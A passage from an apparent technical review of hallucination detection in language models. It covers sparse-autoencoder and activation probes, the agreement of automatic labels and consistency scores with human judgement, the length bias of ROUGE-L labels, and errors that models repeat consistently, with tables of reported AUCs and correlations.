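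A lower score would not necessarily mean a better summary, either. After the intervention, the summary of the Welsh review no longer contained the invented date, but it was also less informative, giving little more than the article's topic. The summary of the boy's story, however, became more informative. To separate these effects, raters would need to judge both the errors in each summary and how much useful information it contained.

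### HalluSAE

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used sparse autoencoders to detect wrong answers from a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. Their method has three steps:

1. **Choose the layers.** For each layer, they measure how far an answer's features lie from the average for correct answers. The gap between wrong and correct answers grew sharply from layer 23 to layer 35, so they used those layers.
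2. **Choose the features.** They calculate how much each feature raises the score of the wrong answer's token relative to the correct one. They keep the 100 features with the largest effects.
3. **Train a linear probe** on those 100 features.

The second step requires known answers, but only during training. GPT-4o labelled each answer as right or wrong, and human experts reviewed the labels.

| Detector | AUC, HaluEval | AUC, TriviaQA |
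|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope, a probe on activations from several layers | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| SAPLMA | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Chen and colleagues trained the probes only on HaluEval, so TriviaQA is the harder test, and HalluSAE barely outperformed HaloScope on it. Unlike Suresh and colleagues, they compared their chosen features with random ones. The random features had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.68 on TriviaQA, depending on the table, and HalluSAE's own AUC is given as 0.80 in most places but 0.84 in another. The chosen features were clearly better in every comparison, but the exact margin is uncertain.

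HalluSAE uses yes-or-no labels, so it does not measure severity. Chen and colleagues also removed 76 ambiguous answers from the HaluEval data, including 18 that were partly correct. Those answers would be the most useful for testing graded severity.

Some of the features may represent particular answers instead of falsehood in general. One was most active when the model wrongly gave the year as 1993. It could represent the year 1993 itself, in which case it might be just as active when 1993 was correct. Another was linked to confusing Tesla with Edison and Newton with Einstein. Features like these could help on a test with similar errors but be of little use elsewhere.

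### Falsehood or unfamiliar names

A probe can predict errors without detecting falsehood if it picks up something that often accompanies errors, such as unfamiliar input. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67% to 51%. More typos also activated more features in the model's sparse autoencoder. A detector based on those features might therefore flag unusual text even when the model's answer is correct.

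Probes can also be tested on reworded statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained SAPLMA and other probes on true and false statements and tested them on altered versions. It argues that the models' representations of truth depend on a statement's superficial resemblance, presumably to text the models saw in training.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the role of familiar names more directly. They asked two open models 12,293 factual questions and divided the wrong answers into detached and associated errors. Detached errors have little to do with the person or thing in the question. For example, a model that knows nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland. Associated errors come from a real but misleading connection, such as saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

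To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its predictions changed. If they changed more than they did for the average correct answer, the error counted as associated. The researchers then trained separate detectors to distinguish each group from correct answers. These are the AUCs for Llama 3 8B:

| Signal | Detached errors | Associated errors |
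|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Popularity is measured by monthly views of the Wikipedia page, which can be looked up without running the model. Popularity predicted detached errors nearly as well as the probes did, so much of the probes' success on these errors could come from recognising obscure names. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, whether or not the answer is true.

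The probes did better than popularity on associated errors, so they must detect something besides popularity. An AUC of 0.69 is still too low to rely on. The attention result is also partly circular, because the researchers used attention to define the two groups.

An overall AUC can hide this weakness. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, so a probe that matched the best result on each group would have an AUC of about 0.89 across all errors. But among the most popular subjects, about 29% of the errors were associated. People probably ask about these subjects more often, so a probe could miss a larger share of errors in everyday use than in tests.

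## Whether automatic scores agree with human judgement

Many of the probes in these tests learned from program-assigned labels. These labels are used in place of human judgements of whether an answer is a hallucination, and inconsistency scores are used in place of human judgements of how much a model's answers differ. The best automatic scores of both kinds agree with people fairly well. Some widely used labels do not, and their errors can make a signal look much better than it is.

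### Inconsistency as people perceive it

Researchers usually test an inconsistency score by checking whether it predicts wrong answers. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, argue that consistency is a property in its own right, and that human judgement of meaning should be the standard for measuring it. They took 100 prompts, half questions about short texts from CoQA and half real user requests to chatbots. One of three small open models answered each prompt ten times, giving 45 pairs of answers per prompt.

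They then recruited 2,976 people online, who each rated five pairs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). Each distinct pair received about five ratings. Wu and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. An answer's consistency is its average similarity to the other nine:

consistency of answer i = (1/9) × Σ similarity(i, j).

An answer that people rated 5 against six of the others and 2 against the remaining three would score 4.

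Wu and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agreement between raters, but they calculated it after dropping the extreme ratings, which raises it. If five people rated every pair at random, the middle three ratings for each pair would have an alpha of roughly 0.2 instead of 0. Some raters were also careless. In a side test where the two answers were identical, 17 of 20 people gave the pair a 5, but the other three gave 4, 3 and 0.

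These are the rank correlations between automatic scores and human-rated consistency, for single answers:

| Score | Computed from | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which compares embeddings | All ten answers | 0.80 |
| Highest token entropy in the answer | One answer | 0.75 |
| Average token entropy | One answer | 0.71 |
| Average token log-probability | One answer | 0.70 |
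| Combination of 16 token-based scores | One answer | about 0.82 |

The combination's small lead over USE does not make it the better measure, because its weights were fitted to the human ratings and USE was not. The 1,000 answers may also hold little more information than 100 independent ones, because answers to the same prompt tend to be about equally consistent. With 100 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.7 to 0.86.

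Wu and colleagues found that USE agreed less with people's ratings of individual pairs on real requests than on CoQA. The correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.70 for Llama's answers and from 0.82 to 0.68 for Gemma's. For Mistral's it was low on both, at 0.53 on CoQA and 0.51 on real requests. When the request was for a recipe for a unique dessert, people rated the consistency of Mistral's answers at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The USE score was 0.63, probably because ten different dessert recipes share most of their vocabulary. For Llama's reflections on introversion, the USE score was instead too low, at 0.51 compared with people's rating of 0.77.

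### Poor alignment or substantial agreement

Wu and colleagues conclude that existing measures typically do not align well with human perceptions. They argue that a correlation of 0.80 shows that a score is related to human ratings but does not make it a substitute for them. They add that correlations considered strong in less precise fields mean less when used to validate a measure of language.

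Still, a correlation of 0.80 can reasonably be called substantial. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a score with this correlation puts about 80% of pairs of answers in the same order as people do. It is also slightly higher than the 0.78 correlation between SelfCheckGPT's best version and the severity ratings of GPT-3's biographies. If inconsistency scores often fail to track hallucination, the main reason is probably not that they measure inconsistency badly, at least for short answers to factual questions.

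Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the gap. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.72, the average of three has a reliability of 0.89, and a perfect measure should reach a correlation of 0.94 on pairs. The limit should be higher for an answer's consistency, which averages nine pairs. USE therefore misses something that people notice. This matters little when sorting prompts into consistent and inconsistent ones, but more when judging a single answer.

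Nobody in the study rated hallucination, and the similarity scale treats contradiction differently than a hallucination detector would. Two answers that differ only in an important date could get a 3 ("roughly equivalent", with some important difference), while two harmless dessert recipes could get a 1 (only the topic in common). If a score matched these ratings perfectly, the recipes would count as more inconsistent than the answers with different dates, even though only the dates show that the model must have been wrong at least once.

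### Automatic labels compared with human ones

A comparison between automatic scores and labels also depends on how the labels were made. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several automatic measures of hallucination with labels from existing datasets in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. People labelled the replies in BEGIN, a collection of three dialogue datasets in which a model should rely on a supplied text. In HaluEval, the labels come from the way the dataset was built, since ChatGPT was instructed to write the false answers.

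The measures were:

- **GPT-4**, an automatic judge. The model was in fact GPT-4o mini.
- **Critic**, a classifier trained on dialogue to spot replies that the source does not support.
- **Knowledge-BERTScore**, the similarity between the reply and the source.
- **Q²**, which writes questions about the reply and checks whether the source gives the same answers.
- **UniEval consistency**, which rates whether a reply agrees with a reference text. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with whether a model's repeated answers agree.
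- **An ensemble** of these five.

The table gives weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound replies, weighted by how common each type is. The last row is the calculated score for a rule that labels every reply a hallucination.

| Measure | BEGIN, CMU | BEGIN, TopicalChat | BEGIN, Wizard | HaluEval, dialogue | HaluEval, questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
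| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Everything hallucinated | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

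Some of the higher scores don't show that a measure can detect hallucinations. In the CMU data, 83% of the replies are hallucinated, so a rule that flags every reply has an F1 of 0.91 on the hallucinated replies and 0 on the rest, for a weighted score of 0.75. UniEval's measure did almost the same, flagging 2,949 of 2,950 replies. The ensemble also did this on CMU and TopicalChat, so only its scores on the other three datasets support its second-best average. On TopicalChat, even GPT-4o mini scored below the rule that flags every reply.

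GPT-4o mini was the most consistent measure, but much of its lead comes from HaluEval. On the three datasets that people labelled, it averaged 0.77, while Critic averaged 0.78. The replies in those datasets came from models of the GPT-2 and T5 generation, whose errors may be easier or harder to spot than those of current models.

The measures can also score refusals differently. Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that some Gemma models tended not to answer. Knowledge-BERTScore rated these models poorly, because a refusal has little in common with the source, while Critic and GPT-4o mini rated them well. A comparison between two models could therefore reverse depending on the measure used.

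### Word overlap and long answers

Researchers testing internal signals have often labelled answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, which takes less work than human judgement. ROUGE-L, one measure of overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is the length of the sequence divided by the length of the reference, and F1 combines the two. Researchers call an answer correct if F1 exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3.

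*The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of F1 scores that mislabel answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a 12-word sentence saying that Jane Austen wrote it and that it was published in 1813. The reference answer is "1813", so recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and F1 is 0.15, which gives the label "hallucination". Asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has, the model answered "23 episodes". The reference is "24 episodes", so F1 is 0.5 and the label is "correct".

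When the reference is a single word and the answer includes it, F1 is 2/(L + 1) for an answer of L words. With a threshold of 0.3, every such correct answer of six or more words is counted as a hallucination. This affected many of Mistral 7B's answers, which were often long despite the instruction to be brief. On one set of questions from Google searches, ROUGE-L rated 7.8% of the model's answers correct, while an automatic judge rated 39% correct.

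Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, measured how well such labels match human ones. Four people each compared 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B with the reference answers. The table shows the range of Cohen's kappa across the four.

| Label | Cohen's kappa with each person |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts | 0.82 to 0.87 |
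| Qwen2.5 72B as a judge | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 |

On this task, the two model-based labels agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The task was easy in one respect, because everyone could see the correct answer and only had to decide whether the other answer was equivalent. ROUGE-L recall did better than F1 because it ignores the length of the answer, but a model could exploit this by listing several guesses.

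### How length creates a false correlation

A poor label does not necessarily favour one signal over another. Santilli and colleagues first consider errors that are unrelated to the signal. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share labelled hallucinated that really are. Their result simplifies to

measured AUC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5).

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every signal's AUC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the best signal should still rank first.

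The ranking can change when something affects both the signal and the errors in the label. Suppose a detector scores answers by length alone, and length has nothing to do with truth. The label is right about short answers but calls every long one a hallucination:

| Answers | Number | Detector's score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 25 | Low | Sound |
| Short and wrong | 25 | Low | Hallucinated |
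| Long and correct | 25 | High | Hallucinated |
| Long and wrong | 25 | High | Hallucinated |

The detector's AUC is 0.5 when measured against the truth, so it can't distinguish true answers from false ones. Its AUC rises to 0.83 when measured against the label, because two thirds of the answers labelled as hallucinations score higher than the sound answers and the remaining third tie with them. On that measure, it would look better than most of the signals in published tests.

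Real signals also depend on length, most obviously the probability of a whole answer. Santilli and colleagues found rank correlations, in absolute value, of 0.9 between this signal and answer length, and of 0.7 between length and ROUGE-L labels with a threshold of 0.1. If length were the only link between the signal and the labels, their correlation would be about 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The measured correlation was 0.7, so length could account for nearly all of it. The signal's correlation with the judge's labels, which were unrelated to length, was 0.1.

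Probes can learn a length bias from their training labels. A probe that Santilli and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of magnitude 0.7 with length and only 0.1 with the judge's labels. A probe trained on the judge's labels had a correlation of 0 with length and 0.4 with the judge's labels. The first probe mostly measured length, and testing it against ROUGE-L labels would not have revealed this.

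Besides length, another possible shared cause is similarity to the reference text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that this similarity explained 81% of the variation in AUC between methods on the four datasets where the prompt already contains the correct and false answers, compared with 8% on the two where models wrote freely.

### Scores under better labels

*The Illusion of Progress* re-evaluates published methods using better labels. The table gives their average AUCs under ROUGE-L labels and under labels from the judge, GPT-4o mini, without example answers in the prompt.

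| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity, from average token probability | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Entropy over wordings, adjusted for length | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

With labels from ROUGE-L, length alone beat every established method on average for both Llama and Mistral. EigenScore, which correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, lost much of its apparent accuracy with labels from the judge, while semantic entropy changed less. Better labels do not lower every result, since some of the scores for Llama rose.

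Among established methods, perplexity had the largest fall, from 0.85 to 0.58 with Mistral on the Google questions. The abstract reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Measured against guessing, which scores 0.5, the drop is larger than either figure, because the method lost about three quarters of its lead.

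An experiment with repetition isolates the effect of length. Copying the sentences in Mistral's answers makes them longer but adds no information, true or false. Four rounds of copying still raised the measured AUC on the Google questions from 0.85 to 0.96 under ROUGE-L.

Length is sometimes a real signal. It still had an AUC of 0.64 under the judge's labels, although refusals may account for some of this. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, and in their tests length ranked last under the judge's labels. A study can guard against a false signal from length by reporting how well length alone predicts the same labels.

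### Errors in the judge's labels

Automatic judges are better than word overlap, but their errors are also systematic. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with human labels for 1,853 TruthfulQA answers and found 95.3% agreement. The judge missed only four of 873 false answers but rejected 83 of 980 correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased.

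Hedging could distort results just as length does. If a model hedges when it is unsure, a correct but hedged answer may have a high uncertainty score. When the judge mistakenly marks that answer wrong, the high score counts as a success for the detector. Kim and colleagues found that detectors give their highest scores to questions on which the model admits doubt, so the judge's and detectors' biases would reinforce each other.

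The wording of a judge's instructions also affects how well it agrees with people. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested newer judges against human labels for factual correctness. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged many correct answers under one prompt, and a prompt closer to the human criterion reduced these false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7's judgements changed much less between prompts. ROUGE-L mostly missed hallucinations in this test, whereas it had flagged too many of Mistral's answers. Whether it flags too many answers or too few probably depends on the threshold and on how closely the answers resemble the references in form.

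As with human raters, agreement varies with the task and with how fine the distinctions are. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which covers invented software packages and functions, an automatic judge agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 responses, with a kappa of 0.91. The humans re-examined every disagreement before settling their labels, which may have raised these figures. The judge and the humans agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the 42 responses that both called hallucinations. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 for a judge that sorted 521 citation details into three categories. The judge was stricter than the human annotator, who accepted a preprint and its published version as the same work. A high kappa for yes-or-no labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge's severity grades match human ones.

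A probe trained on a judge's labels may learn the judge's labelling patterns. This could help explain why SAPLMA did well on HaluBench, which was labelled by an automatic judge, but not on RAGTruth, which was labelled by experts. However, the datasets also differ in topics and in the share of hallucinated answers.

Human labels also contain errors. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found that a GPT model and a Gemini model agreed with each other but not with the dataset's human label on about 9% of examples. When people reviewed the examples on which at least one model disagreed with the label, they labelled 83% as hallucinated in one dataset and 73% in another. The models' accuracy rose under the revised labels. Nobody reviewed the examples on which both models agreed with the original label, so any false answer that all three marked as correct kept that label.

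## Errors that a model repeats consistently

The main objection to using inconsistency scores as a guide to severity is that a model can repeat the same error consistently. Such an error gets as low a score as a correct answer, however severe it is. How much this matters depends on how common persistent errors are and whether they tend to be worse than errors that vary between responses.

### Right or wrong, stable or unstable

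Whether an answer is right and whether it stays the same are separate questions, which gives four cases:

| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | In a passage about a man called Lyggett, the model nearly always picks the true continuation, that he trained for the Croatian national boxing team | Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the model picks the hare under some prompts and the tortoise under others |
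| Wrong | Asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, the model answers "baseball" three times out of three, but he is a footballer | Asked who composed "The Mission", the model answers "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors", but it was Ennio Morricone |

The first row comes from *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi) and the second from *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026). An inconsistency score can separate the columns but not the rows, so it would flag the hare and "The Mission" but not the baseball answer. It detects hallucinations only to the extent that right answers are usually stable and wrong ones usually aren't.

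A model may give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt but change it when someone rewords the question. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested this on 48 graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 mini answered every question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders. In Ding's main tests, which kept the order fixed, about four fifths of this model's samples agreed on an answer. But its most common answer stayed the same in all three orders for only 35% of the questions. Some of the agreement evidently came from the position of an option rather than its content.

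*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls repeated errors "stubborn", while Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that no rewording corrects. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for arbitrary errors. The two senses overlap, although they sound like opposites. A model that gives an obscure person a different false birthplace each time it is asked is confabulating in both senses, because its answers are arbitrary and never right. An inconsistency score would detect this kind of error well.

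### Reordered and reworded prompts

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models, from GPT-J to Llama 3, on eight benchmarks in which the model picks one of several answers. They asked each question under many versions of the prompt that should make no difference to the answer. They then calculated two measures:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers. It describes a whole benchmark.
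- **Self-consistency** is the chance that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same answer. It describes a single question.

Suppose a model sees a question with its options in 20 different orders and picks one answer 18 times and another twice. The question counts towards ambiguity because the answer changed at least once. Its self-consistency is (18 × 17 + 2 × 1)/(20 × 19), or 0.81. Ganesh and colleagues call an answer "prompt-agnostic" if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, so this one qualifies. With a 17–3 split, self-consistency would be 0.73 and they would call the answer random, even if it was right under the original prompt.

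These are the ranges across the 16 models on the three main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What changed in the prompt | Accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | Order of six example questions (50 versions) | 20% to 39% | 14% to 23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR, continuations of Wikipedia passages | Wording (10 versions) | 30% to 53% | 37% to 48% |
| Med-HALT, medical exam questions | Order of the options (20 versions) | 28% to 40% | 31% to 70% |

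Accuracy barely depended on the prompt. Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% on Med-HALT, with a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points across prompt versions, yet it changed its answer on about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer on only 31%, a difference that accuracy alone does not show.

The figures also give a minimum for the share of questions on which a model repeats the same error. Llama3-8B-Instruct never changed its answer on 69% of the Med-HALT questions. Its average accuracy was 35%, so it can have been right every time on at most 35% of the questions. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer every time on at least 34%. For GPT-NeoX-20B on TruthfulQA, the same calculation gives at least 57% of all questions, or more than two thirds of its errors.

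Ganesh and colleagues conclude that errors on TruthfulQA are mostly persistent, while those on Med-HALT are often close to guesses. This makes sense because TruthfulQA's questions target popular myths. But the prompts were also changed differently for the two benchmarks. Reordering the options can trigger the kind of position bias that Ding found, while reordering the examples leaves the question unchanged. Applying the same change to both benchmarks would show how much of the contrast comes from the questions.

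The results were similar on two of the other five benchmarks and more erratic on the remaining three, which test common sense or ask whether a statement is true. On one of these three, TrueFalse, several of the older models changed their answer on every statement and were about 50% accurate, so they were presumably guessing. Llama3-8B-Instruct changed its answer on 13% of the statements.

Giving a model outside facts can turn a persistent error into an unstable one. When Ganesh and colleagues added passages retrieved from Wikipedia to the prompt, the models made fewer persistent errors overall, but some of those errors became random answers. In one case, Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly always said that a bar owner called Tarracino retired in 1992. With retrieval, some wordings of the prompt retrieved a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model answered correctly. Self-consistency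 fell from 0.82 to 0.45, so an inconsistency score would have risen as the model improved.

### Whether detectors find consistency or correctness

Ganesh and colleagues also claim that existing detectors detect consistency instead of correctness. They tested four scores, none of which samples repeated answers:

- **Perplexity** is based on the average token probability of the chosen option.
- **Entropy** measures how evenly the model's preference spreads over the options.
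- **Surprisal** compares the activations for the question with those for the question followed by the answer.
- **SelfCheck** asks the model whether the chosen answer is correct and takes the probability of "Yes". Despite its name, it does not compare samples as SelfCheckGPT does.

For each model, they averaged a detector's score over the right answers and over the wrong ones, which gave 16 pairs of averages. They then used a Wilcoxon test to estimate how likely differences this systematic would be if the detector did not distinguish the two groups. They repeated the test with prompt-agnostic and random answers in place of right and wrong ones. The table gives the p-values, and lower values mean a more systematic difference.

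| Benchmark | Compared groups | Perplexity | Entropy | Surprisal | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Right and wrong | .899 | .063 | .782 | .065 |
| TruthfulQA | Consistent and random | <.001 | <.001 | .025 | <.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Right and wrong | .039 | <.001 | .231 | .001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Consistent and random | <.001 | <.001 | .003 | .058 |
| Med-HALT | Right and wrong | <.001 | .404 | .003 | .003 |
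| Med-HALT | Consistent and random | <.001 | <.001 | .008 | <.001 |

Most of the table supports the claim of "consistency, not correctness". In eight of the 12 comparisons, the p-value is lower for consistency than for correctness, and in two both are below .001. It is lower for correctness in the other two, which are SelfCheck on Wiki-FACTOR (.001 for correctness and .058 for consistency) and surprisal on Med-HALT (.003 and .008). Using the usual cut-off of .05, the detectors distinguished consistent answers from random ones in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but they also distinguished right answers from wrong ones in six. "Consistency more reliably than correctness" would therefore be a fairer summary.

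Even that is uncertain, because a p-value does not measure the size of a difference. If all 16 models had slightly higher average scores for wrong answers than for right ones, the p-value would be about .00003 even if the difference was too small to be useful. The test also ignores how much individual answers vary around each average, which determines whether a detector can sort them. The 16 models come from only six families, so they are not 16 independent trials. Calculating two AUCs for each model, one for correctness and one for consistency, would answer the question more directly.

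When Ganesh and colleagues lowered the self-consistency threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, the SelfCheck exception on Wiki-FACTOR disappeared, with p-values of .176 for correctness and below .001 for consistency. This is also odd, because the threshold only decides which answers count as consistent and should not affect the comparison of right and wrong answers. The calculation must therefore differ in some way from the published description.

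### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer make a similar point with better evidence in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026). They trained each of ten open models to predict its chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly before it answered. If a model can detect its own persistent errors internally, this training should bring out that ability.

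They defined accuracy as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. With H for the entropy over the options and M for the number of options, they also measured

output consistency = 1 − H / log M,

which is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when the options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives 94% to one of four options and 2% to each of the others. Its output consistency is 0.79. If the favoured option is right, accuracy is 0.94, and if it is wrong, accuracy is 0.02, but output consistency is the same either way.

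The models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy before training, and the average correlation on new topics was 0.73 after training. Part of this gain may come from reading the prediction off a probe instead of asking for a number, but an increase this large suggests the models learned something useful.

They learned different things depending on the subject. On a test of medical topics that were not in its training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy and at 0.94 with the consistency of its outputs. The predictions were far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. They never fell below 25%, the chance level, although the model's accuracy on such questions was close to zero.

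Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute this to how closely the arithmetic test questions resembled the training questions. When they trained models on arithmetic and tested them on science and medicine, the predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training questions, the more the predictions resembled output consistency.

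The models could learn which kinds of question they tend to get wrong, but this did not carry over to unfamiliar subjects, where they relied instead on how settled their answer was. The study used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first. Larger models, or ones that check their working, might do better.

### How common persistent errors are

Estimates of the share of errors that are persistent range from about an eighth to three quarters, largely because the definitions differ. Darshan and colleagues drew three samples per question and called an error persistent if at least two of them agreed. By that standard, 59% to 77% of the errors of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were persistent, depending on the dataset. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, required all three extra samples to agree with the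 original answer, which was true of six of the 17 errors in their test.

*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that refine a whole answer in steps instead of writing it token by token. Its criterion was stricter still, requiring strong agreement both within a run and across 20 runs. Only 13.4% of errors met it, and nearly all of these were unanimous.

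Whether an error appears persistent depends heavily on the number of samples. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, that answer will appear in all of 3 samples about half the time, but in all of 15 samples only 3.5% of the time. Taking more samples therefore makes it easier to detect that an error is unstable, although no number of samples can prove that it is persistent.

Whether an error repeats also depends on the model. Darshan and colleagues compared two diffusion models on 347 questions that both got wrong. On 181 of them, the first model repeated its error while the second gave varying answers. The reverse happened on 17.

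*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as persistent only if all 15 samples have the same meaning as the main answer. It measures how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the range of AUCs over four models and two datasets.

| Signal | Persistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
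| Token probability | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Probe on activations | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |

The first row follows almost entirely from the definition, because semantic entropy is lowest when all the samples agree. The probe's results are more informative because the definition does not determine them. Persistent errors were also harder for the probe to detect, but the activations still contained some sign of error that the repeated answers did not. The probes needed labelled training examples, and they scored lower, from 0.69 to 0.79, when the training and test questions came from different datasets.

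To avoid the same circularity, Darshan and colleagues based their signal for the diffusion models only on how an answer developed within a single run. Persistent errors were again harder to detect than varying ones in all six comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only four. The AUC for persistent errors was 0.60 to 0.79, so they were still partly detectable.

Tan and colleagues compared nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 72B, and found that varying errors became much rarer with size, while persistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Persistent errors could therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models become more accurate, which would make inconsistency scores less useful.

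Ding's main study supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini on the science questions but no more accurate. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test with ten samples per question, this error rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, a newer and stronger model, and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some of these persistent errors are probably mistakes in the answer key. If a capable model gives the same answer 50 times and the key has a different one, the key may be wrong. Ding found at least one question where this seemed likely. Ganesh and colleagues list as a persistent error the choice of Enrico Fermi as an American winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Fermi was born in Italy but became a US citizen, so not everyone would call this a hallucination.

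A second model can catch many of the errors that a model repeats consistently, but two models that agree may still both be wrong. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had a persistent error. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about five expected by chance. These results are compatible because Tan and colleagues' figure includes questions that the second model got right, while Ding's covers only questions that both models got wrong, and each of those had only three wrong options.

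### Errors made with high certainty

Studies of high certainty overlap with studies of repeated errors, because high certainty usually means that the model gave its answer a high probability. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five models 22,267 factual questions before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Each model gave 38 to 104 of these before the training and 560 to 2,061 after it, a 10- to 35-fold increase.

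The models also gave more correct answers with near certainty, so the raw increase exaggerates the loss of reliability. Errors rose from 3–4% to 11–26% of all near-certain answers. When the researchers sampled the assistant models' near-certain errors ten more times, 68.4% repeated the same false answer. The AUC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for the original models and 0.51 for the assistants, which matches Liu's low figure on TruthfulQA.

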